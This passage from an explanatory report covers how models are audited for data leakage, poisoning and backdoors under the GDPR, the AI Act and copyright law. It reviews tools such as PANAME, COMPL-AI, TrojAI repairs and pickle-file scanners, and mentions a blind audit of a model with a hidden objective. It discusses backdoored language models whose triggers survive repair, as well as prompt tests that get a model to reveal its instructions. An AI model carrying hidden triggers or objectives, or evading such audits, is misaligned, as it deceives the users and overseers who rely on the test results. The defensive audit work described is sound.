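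A provider can also build a system around a model that is not anonymous, for example with output filters and restricted access. CNIL accepts that use of the system may then fall outside the GDPR, but only if attack tests on the whole system support this. The tests should include attempts to reach the model itself.

Providers should repeat the analysis as attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data, the provider must consider whether this is a data breach, and notify CNIL within 72 hours if it is likely to put people at risk. A provider that had done a sufficient, documented analysis might not be liable if an unforeseeable advance later made extraction possible, so a detailed, dated test report can be useful even after a new attack disproves its conclusion. In serious cases, CNIL may require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

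Few companies have the expertise to run such tests. In June 2025, CNIL and three partners launched a project to build a shared software library (CNIL, *PANAME*, 2025). The partners are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN, which does most of the development, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. In its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), CNIL invited organisations to test the library from April 2026 and asked whether they could supply reference models.

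The first version of PANAME came out on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson (2026) in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* lists its attacks as membership inference, data reconstruction and attribute inference, with black-box or white-box access. About thirty companies tried it before release, and it works with local models and online services, according to Aubard (2026) in *PANAME*. Each audit connects to a model, prepares datasets, runs an attack, calculates risk measures and writes a report. CNIL warns that a negative result cannot definitively rule out a leak, so a PANAME report that finds no leak does not prove that a model is anonymous.

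Attack tests can involve processing personal data. CNIL told the volunteers to use only models and data they had obtained lawfully, to work in a secure environment with restricted access, and not to use the results to make decisions about individuals. An auditor who extracts a real patient's diagnosis has to protect it like any other medical record.

### Purpose limitation

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. For a model in development, the EDPB expects a description of the model's type, its expected functions and what the developer already knows about its future use.

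Overlearning seems to make it impossible for a developer to say what training data was used for, so any stated purpose would be incomplete. A model trained to recognise moods may also help to recognise race or identity. No test can list everything such a model has learned, because a probe finds only attributes that the tester thought of and has labelled examples for.

The usual reply is that the law governs what organisations do with data and why. An ability that the model acquired by accident is not a purpose, because the company did not aim for it. If the company later turns its mood classifier into a race classifier, that is a new use, which needs its own purpose and legal basis. A successful re-purposing test shows that such a change would be easy, but not that anyone has made it.

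This reply is convincing for purpose limitation, but overlearning still matters under other GDPR rules. Data minimisation allows an organisation to process only the personal data its purpose requires. If a phone sends a server a long representation when a mood label would do, a probe that recovers the user's race is good evidence that the phone sends too much. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about race, health and sexual orientation. In *OT*, a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that this protection covers data that reveals such characteristics only indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation. It is unsettled whether the protection also covers a representation that nobody has yet probed.

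### Poisoning and confidentiality under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with poisoning directly. Article 15, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and requires providers to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so these duties would cover a loan classifier like the backdoored one in the bank example.

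The article's text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls "where appropriate" for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack. Three of them correspond to tests described earlier:

| Attack named in Article 15 | Relevant test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Resistance point of the training pipeline | The easiest backdoor measured needs at least this many poisoned examples |
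| Model poisoning, through pre-trained components | Backdoor scan of the component | The component probably has no backdoor of the kinds the scanner detects reliably |
| Confidentiality attacks | Membership inference and extraction | These attacks failed with the access and effort used |

The article sets no thresholds, so the provider has to argue that a result is appropriate to the risk. A resistance point of 16 examples might be acceptable if three trusted doctors label all the training data, but it would be hard to defend if anyone on the internet could contribute. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models.

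The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, it moved the deadline for uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the same new dates. The GDPR already applies, so a hospital cannot wait until 2028 to test whether its model leaks patient data.

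### Technical standards and COMPL-AI

Technical standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more precise. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request, including the draft prEN 18282 on cybersecurity for AI systems. They missed the original April 2025 deadline and in October 2025 announced measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a listed standard, an audit can support the provider's case but does not create that presumption.

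ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, a test suite for language models based on the Act, in October 2024. It translates the Act's general principles into technical requirements and scores models on existing benchmarks. For security, it tests whether a prompt can make a model abandon or reveal its instructions. For privacy, it tests whether a model outputs personal details associated with a name, and for copyright, whether it continues passages from protected works.

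Such a benchmark is useful for comparing models, but the original COMPL-AI suite did not search for planted triggers, measure how much poisoned data a training pipeline could withstand, or run membership inference with reference models. Its standard prompts are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so a backdoored model could score the same as a clean one. A provider that cites a COMPL-AI score for Article 15 still needs separate evidence on poisoning and on leakage from its own fine-tuning data.

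### Whether a model contains copies

Copyright law raises a similar question about what a model contains, and courts in London and Munich gave apparently opposite answers within one week in November 2025.

The Munich case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of them, because the matching texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court held that the law covers copies in any form, including lyrics that exist only as numbers spread over a model's many parameters. It also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining did not apply, because the exception allows copying for analysis and memorising the lyrics went beyond that.

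On 4 November, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from descriptions. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that a model which does not store or reproduce copyright works is not a copy of them.

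The two courts had different evidence. In Munich, the claimant had outputs that matched its lyrics. In London, Getty mainly argued that the model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it, whether or not the weights still held any images. An English court that saw extracted copies of the works in dispute might decide differently. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) targeted 350,000 of Stable Diffusion's most duplicated training images and recovered near-copies of about 100. It is therefore useful to test whether a model contains a particular work.

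The rulings also do not settle how easy a work must be to extract. Simple prompts produced the lyrics in the Munich case, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised far more of *The Da Vinci Code* than anyone could realistically extract. Whether the rest counts as a copy is a legal question that cannot be settled by measurement. An expert report should give both the amount memorised and the amount that can realistically be extracted, along with the prompts and the results for unseen control texts, so that a court can apply either standard.

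The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Anyone relying on either ruling should check for a later decision.

### Requests for erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data. If a model contains a patient's data, deleting the patient's record from the database does not remove the data from the model. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the record, but this can be very expensive. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model, for example by training it further to give the record a lower probability.

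A tester can check the result by comparing it with retraining:

1. Choose the records to forget and apply the unlearning method.
2. Train one or more reference models with the same settings on the remaining data.
3. Run extraction and membership tests for the forgotten records on both kinds of model.
4. Check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain.
5. Compare accuracy on the real task, because a model that has forgotten everything would also pass an extraction test.

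Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2024) built a public test of this kind, *TOFU*. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained a language model on them. An unlearning method must then remove what the model learned about some of these authors. A statistical test compares the resulting model's answers with those of a model that was never trained on the removed authors. The method passes if this comparison finds no clear difference, which is easier when there is little data. The smallest version removes only two authors, so the comparison uses just 40 questions.

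A model can pass a test because it has suppressed information that is still in its weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits each. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding mostly reversed it. A tester should therefore repeat the tests after compressing the model and after further fine-tuning, which can also bring suppressed information back.

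Unlearning can also go too far. In the earlier LiRA example, models trained without a certain record gave it an average score of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If an unlearned model gives it −3, the record is no longer memorised in the usual sense, but the score is four standard deviations below that average. An attacker could infer that the record was once in the training data and was later removed. The test should therefore flag unusually low scores as well as high ones.

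Even a perfect match with a retrained model shows only that the model behaves as if it had never seen the record. The same patient may appear in a colleague's letter that remained in the training data, and the retrained model will have learned from that letter too. The provider may also have kept an older copy of the model, which no test of the new one can detect. Evidence of deletion therefore has to come partly from the provider's records, including which files it removed, which data it used in the new training run and what it did with earlier versions.

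## Fitting the tests into a development pipeline

Developers need to plan some of the best tests for leakage before training. They have to insert canaries into the training data, and membership inference requires comparable records that were kept out of it. They can run other tests after training, but have to repeat them whenever the model changes.

The schedule below lists the tests in order. In the cost column, "low" means the test needs no extra training runs, "medium" means about one, and "high" means many. P marks tests to prepare before training, F marks those to rerun after fine-tuning, and C marks those to rerun after compression.

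| Stage | Test | Access | Cost | Who runs it | What stops the process | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Check of sources; held-out records set aside | Raw data | Low | Data team | A source nobody can identify, or no comparable records to hold out | P |
| Intake of outside models | File scan for malicious code | Model file | Low | Security team | Loading instructions nobody can explain | F, C |
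| Intake, and again before release | Backdoor scan | Weights, some clean inputs | Low | Security team | A recovered trigger that works on fresh inputs | F, C |
| Tuning | Resistance point | Whole training pipeline | High | Developers | Outsiders could plausibly supply that many poisoned examples | P, F |
| Training | Canary audit | Training data, finished model | Low | Privacy team | A lower bound on epsilon above the promised value, or a canary someone could extract | P, F |
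| Before release | Membership inference | Outputs, list of members, reference models | Medium to high | Testers outside the development team | Too many members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate, overall or among the most exposed | P, F, C |
| Before release | Extraction | Token probabilities | Low | Same testers | A private record comes out within the allowed number of tries | F, C |
| Before release | Probes for sensitive attributes | Representations, labelled examples | Low | Same testers | An attribute is recoverable from data that leaves the user's device | F, C |
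| Later updates | Every test marked F or C | As above | As above | As above | Any limit above, or a clear decline from the last version | – |

The team should write down the numerical limits before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a developer facing a deadline will be tempted to accept whatever the model scored.

### What to prepare and what to repeat

Suppose a hospital plans to fine-tune a language model on 100,000 patient letters. It first holds out all the letters of a random tenth of its patients, so that no patient's letters end up on both sides of the split. It then writes 1,000 canaries, flips a coin for each and adds the roughly 500 that come up heads to the training data. It saves the coin flips, the code and the settings, because the reference models have to use the same ones. If one fine-tuning run takes four hours, the hospital has to budget 64 hours of computing for 16 reference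 models. It also has to keep the held-out letters away from the team preparing the next update, because they are useful only as long as nobody trains on them.

Compression needs its own round of tests because it can activate a dormant backdoor or bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. A differential privacy guarantee, however, still holds after any later processing that does not use the training data again, so rounding the weights leaves epsilon unchanged. Fine-tuning on the same patients' letters uses the data again, so the epsilons add up. A run with an epsilon of 2 followed by one with an epsilon of 1 guarantees only an epsilon of 3 overall.

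### Scanning model files for malicious code

A downloaded model file can run malicious code as soon as someone loads it, before the model has answered any queries. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the model. Those instructions can import and call almost any function on the machine, so an attacker can add one that deletes files or steals passwords. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other formats that let an attacker inject code, including joblib, ONNX and HDF5.

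Safer formats such as safetensors store only data. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model hub, advises developers to use safetensors, keep pickle files out of production and take models only from contributors they trust. But pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created on the hub in the year to June 2026. *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* (Chhabria) cites a figure of about 45% for popular models. *DITTO* covered only new repositories, which may explain part of the gap.

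A file scanner reads the loading instructions without carrying them out. Most scanners compare the names of imported functions with lists of safe or dangerous ones, which works poorly because harmless models sometimes need functions that an attacker could also use. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%) in a test by Qin and colleagues. Their own scanner, DITTO, simulates the instructions step by step and checks how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. However, the researchers assembled that benchmark themselves, and with only 92 malicious files, the true miss rate could still be about 3% even for similar attacks.

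Another option is a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list. *PickleBall* (2025) describes one that blocked all known attacks. However, the loader also rejected some harmless models, 51 of 252 according to Qin.

These checks don't detect backdoors in the weights. A file scanner treats the weights as a block of numbers to copy into memory, so the backdoored loan classifier from the bank example would pass without a warning. Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes malicious loading code but leaves a backdoor in the weights unchanged. Hugging Face's scan had labelled 5,840 of the pickle-based files in Qin's sample "safe", and a buyer could easily take that to mean the weights had no backdoors.

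ModelAudit, the scanner Chhabria describes, also checks the distribution of the weights. The announcement gives no detection rate for backdoors, so this check cannot replace a proper backdoor scan. The tool suits an automated pipeline because it runs offline, never loads the model and reports in a format that build systems can read.

### One failed test, followed through repair

Suppose a company buys a traffic-sign classifier and scans it for backdoors. The scan recovers a small patch that makes the model classify other signs as "speed limit", and the patch works on 98% of new photographs. The company stops the release, and its security team keeps an unmodified copy of the model file and asks the supplier about the training data. The safest next step is to discard the model and train another on trusted data. If the company cannot afford that, it can try to repair the model.

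Reese and colleagues describe filters that can reject suspicious inputs when the model is in use, or blur images to destroy the trigger. They also describe methods that change the model's weights. One of these, SEAM, first trains the model on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its real task and the backdoor. SEAM then restores the real task with a small set of correctly labelled images.

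TrojAI scored such repairs with a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Suppose the company's repair cuts attack success from 98% to 30% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%. The first factor is 68/98, or 0.694, and the second is 86/90, or 0.956, so Fidelity is 0.66. A repair that cut attack success to 1% but accuracy to 60% would also score 0.66. Neither model would be acceptable in a car, because the first still misreads 30% of the signs that carry the patch and the second misreads 40% of ordinary signs. An audit should therefore report both factors and set a limit for each.

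On TrojAI's image classifiers, pruning weights scored 0.52, while the best method listed scored 0.97 and left attack success at 7%. That method compares the model's internal values for each input with those for 300 clean images, then rejects or corrects suspicious inputs. But its developers had trained it on 288 other sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and on examples of poisoned inputs, and few buyers have such a collection.

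Repairs scored much worse on language models, for which TrojAI replaced accuracy with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The best entry in the published results scored 0.52. Even that overstates the success, because TrojAI also ran the repairs on clean models and set the first factor to 1 for them, which gives a method credit for leaving a clean model alone. The published averages imply that about three in seven of the models were clean, so a method that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. After the best repair, the triggers still worked 66% of the time.

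The company can measure attack success only with the patch its scan recovered, whereas TrojAI's evaluators knew the real triggers. If the attacker's patch looks different, a repair could disable the recovered patch while the attacker's still works.

A clean scan after the repair is weak reassurance too, because a weakened backdoor can be harder to find. Reese and colleagues took four detectors that had scored perfectly on one set of language models and ran them on 12 others whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In a separate test on question-answering models, the typical loss in ROC-AUC was below 0.05, so the effect is not universal. None of these models had been repaired, but a repaired model whose trigger works 30% of the time is similar.

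The programme concluded that complete removal is still an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain that a model is clean afterwards.

### Fixing one property can worsen another

Repairing a model can also make it fail a test it had already passed. For example, the photographs the company uses to retrain its classifier become training data, so the model may leak them.

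*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) reviews the research on such side effects. The table lists some of them. Adversarial training here means training on inputs altered slightly to fool the model.

| Defence | Intended benefit | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Fewer errors on altered inputs | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, accuracy gaps between classes |
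| Removing outliers and retraining | Less poisoning | Membership and attribute inference, treatment of minorities |
| Differential privacy | Less leakage about individual records | Accuracy gaps between groups, possibly errors on altered inputs |
| Fairness constraints | More equal treatment of groups | Membership inference, poisoning |
| Publishing explanations of decisions | Easier detection of bias | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data |

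Outlier removal is the most awkward case for an auditor. The retrained model memorises other records that were previously less exposed, which can offset the privacy gained by deleting the unusual records that are easiest to identify. A team that deletes the 500 most exposed records to remove poison will miss this if it retests only the old list.

Duddu and colleagues trace most of these effects to overfitting and memorisation, and offer a way to predict new ones. The tester looks for a factor that affects both the defence and the risk. For example, membership inference exploits differences in how a model behaves on data it was trained on and other data. Adversarial training increases these differences and so should raise the risk, while differential privacy reduces them and should lower it. When several factors have opposing effects, the method relies on expert judgement about which one dominates.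 I would use its predictions to choose which tests to rerun.

Amulet is a library for running such tests, described by Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) in *AMULET*. It covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, and has a common interface for attacks and defences. In one experiment, Waheed and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to judge the tone of film reviews. They poisoned some of the 67,349 training records and measured whether DP-SGD also protected against the backdoor.

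| Poisoned records | Attack success, ordinary training | With epsilon 8 | With epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor at 67 records but had no effect at 3,367. A team that tested only one of these amounts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The defence lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 points at an epsilon of 8 and by up to 7.6 points at an epsilon of 1.

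Waheed and colleagues say the pattern arises because privacy guarantees weaken for groups of records. That explains the direction of the effect but not its size. With an epsilon of 1 per record, the standard guarantee for 67 records is an epsilon of 67, which rules out practically nothing. They observed protection at that level, but the guarantee doesn't imply it, so a developer has to measure it again for a different model or trigger.

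ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as unlikely in context, kept attack success at 7–8% regardless of the amount of poisoned data and lowered accuracy by about two points. But the trigger was the meaningless string "cf", which is easy to spot, so a trigger made of ordinary words would be a harder test.

### Whether results from research models hold for public ones

The limits in the schedule depend on published error rates, which researchers usually measure on models they trained themselves. *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 910 public image classifiers trained on 42 datasets to check whether such results carry over to public models, and found that they often did not.

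Neural Cleanse raised false alarms on 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Zhang's team assumed that these models were clean because their sources had no reason to plant backdoors. The recovered triggers that the team inspected also looked like a bird or a digit rather than a planted patch. Both datasets have ten classes, and the rates are close to the 21% that chance would produce for that many classes at the usual cut-off. A company that scans at the default setting can expect to investigate about one in seven to one in five of its clean models.

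Two other detectors, STRIP and NEO, raised no false alarms. They look for triggers in incoming images instead of examining the model. They were also faster, taking 32 and 18 seconds on one small model, against 802 seconds for Neural Cleanse. But the study used only clean models and clean images, so it does not show how many backdoors any of the three would catch.

Membership inference was generally weaker on public models than earlier papers had suggested. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN models, one of the better attacks had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.565. This is probably because public models overfit less, as researchers who study attacks seldom spend much time tuning the models they attack. CIFAR-100 models in well-known attack papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public ones.

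Public models can still leak. The same attack scored above 0.8 on nearly all the models trained to tell 200 bird species apart. Zhang and colleagues also used simpler attacks than LiRA, which needs matching reference models, because repeating a public model's whole training history to build them would be expensive. Some poorly trained research models leaked less than public ones with a similar gap between training and test accuracy, so a careless experiment can understate the risk as well as overstate it. Before relying on a published threshold, a tester should try it on a few well-trained models of the same type.

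### What limited access hides from an outside auditor

An outside auditor has less reason than the developer to want the model to pass, but usually has less access to it. In Anthropic's blind audit, the only team that missed the hidden objective was the one that could only query the model. With query access alone, an auditor cannot run most of the scheduled tests, including weight analysis, canary insertion and representation probing. Without a list of training records, the auditor also cannot check the results of a membership attack. Output filters may hide a leak that anyone with the weights could exploit. The provider could also connect the auditor to a different version of the model from the one it sells.

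A provider may have good reasons not to hand over its weights or patient data. TrojAI's arrangement with NIST suggests a compromise: an auditor sends test code to run on the provider's machines. The provider would keep its model, and the auditor would get results that depend on the weights. Someone still has to check that the output does not reveal private records, and the auditor needs some assurance that the provider ran the right code on the right model.

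### Records that tie a result to a model

Cryptography can supply part of that assurance. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and the fingerprint changes if even one of the model's weights does. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a record and that nobody has altered it since. A provider could sign a statement containing the model's hash and the test result, and a buyer could check that the hash matches the file they received.

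A signature alone does not prove that the test took place, because the provider could sign an invented result. Some processors can help with this. They run software in a protected area of memory and sign a description of what they ran, using a key built into the chip. A hardware-backed test would go as follows:

1. The provider commits to the hash of the model it intends to release.
2. The auditor commits to the hashes of the test code and test data, and fixes the random seed.
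3. The protected area loads all of these and computes the hashes itself.
4. It runs the test and signs one record containing the hashes, the seed and the result.
5. A buyer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the model's hash with their own copy.

Fixing the seed in advance stops a provider from running a noisy test twenty times and publishing the best result. A compressed copy of the model has a different hash, so the record is not valid for it. This is useful because the copy needs new tests anyway. A customer of an online service has no file to compare, so the service would have to run the model in protected hardware and prove which version is answering.

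The buyer still has to trust the chip maker and the security of the chip. An authentic record also doesn't show that the test was a good one. For example, it could prove that a scanner found no backdoor in this exact file, but not that the scanner is good at finding backdoors.

### What organisations do now

File scanning is the most clearly established of these practices. When Qin's team checked 10,125 files that might contain pickle code, 8,859 already had a valid scan result from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub also displays the functions a pickle file imports, and Hugging Face recommends signed commits, which show who uploaded a file.

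There are fewer documented cases of developers testing what a model's weights contain. VaultGemma's developers published an extraction test but no audit of epsilon. Companies that tried PANAME before its release showed interest in it, but that doesn't show they would hold back a model because of its results.

The tools are still fragmented. Waheed and colleagues surveyed 11 existing libraries and found none that covered security, privacy and fairness together or tested how a defence against one risk affects another. Results are also hard to reproduce. Zhang's team searched four years of papers from ten leading conferences and found no published target models from research on membership inference or model stealing.

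Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team, or use a certification body, to test models before critical use. They also call for checks on where models come from, input filters and monitoring after release, because no single safeguard is enough. A dedicated team would have large gaps to fill, since their own programme did not evaluate detectors on speech models, advanced reasoning models, AI agents, or language models much above seven billion parameters.
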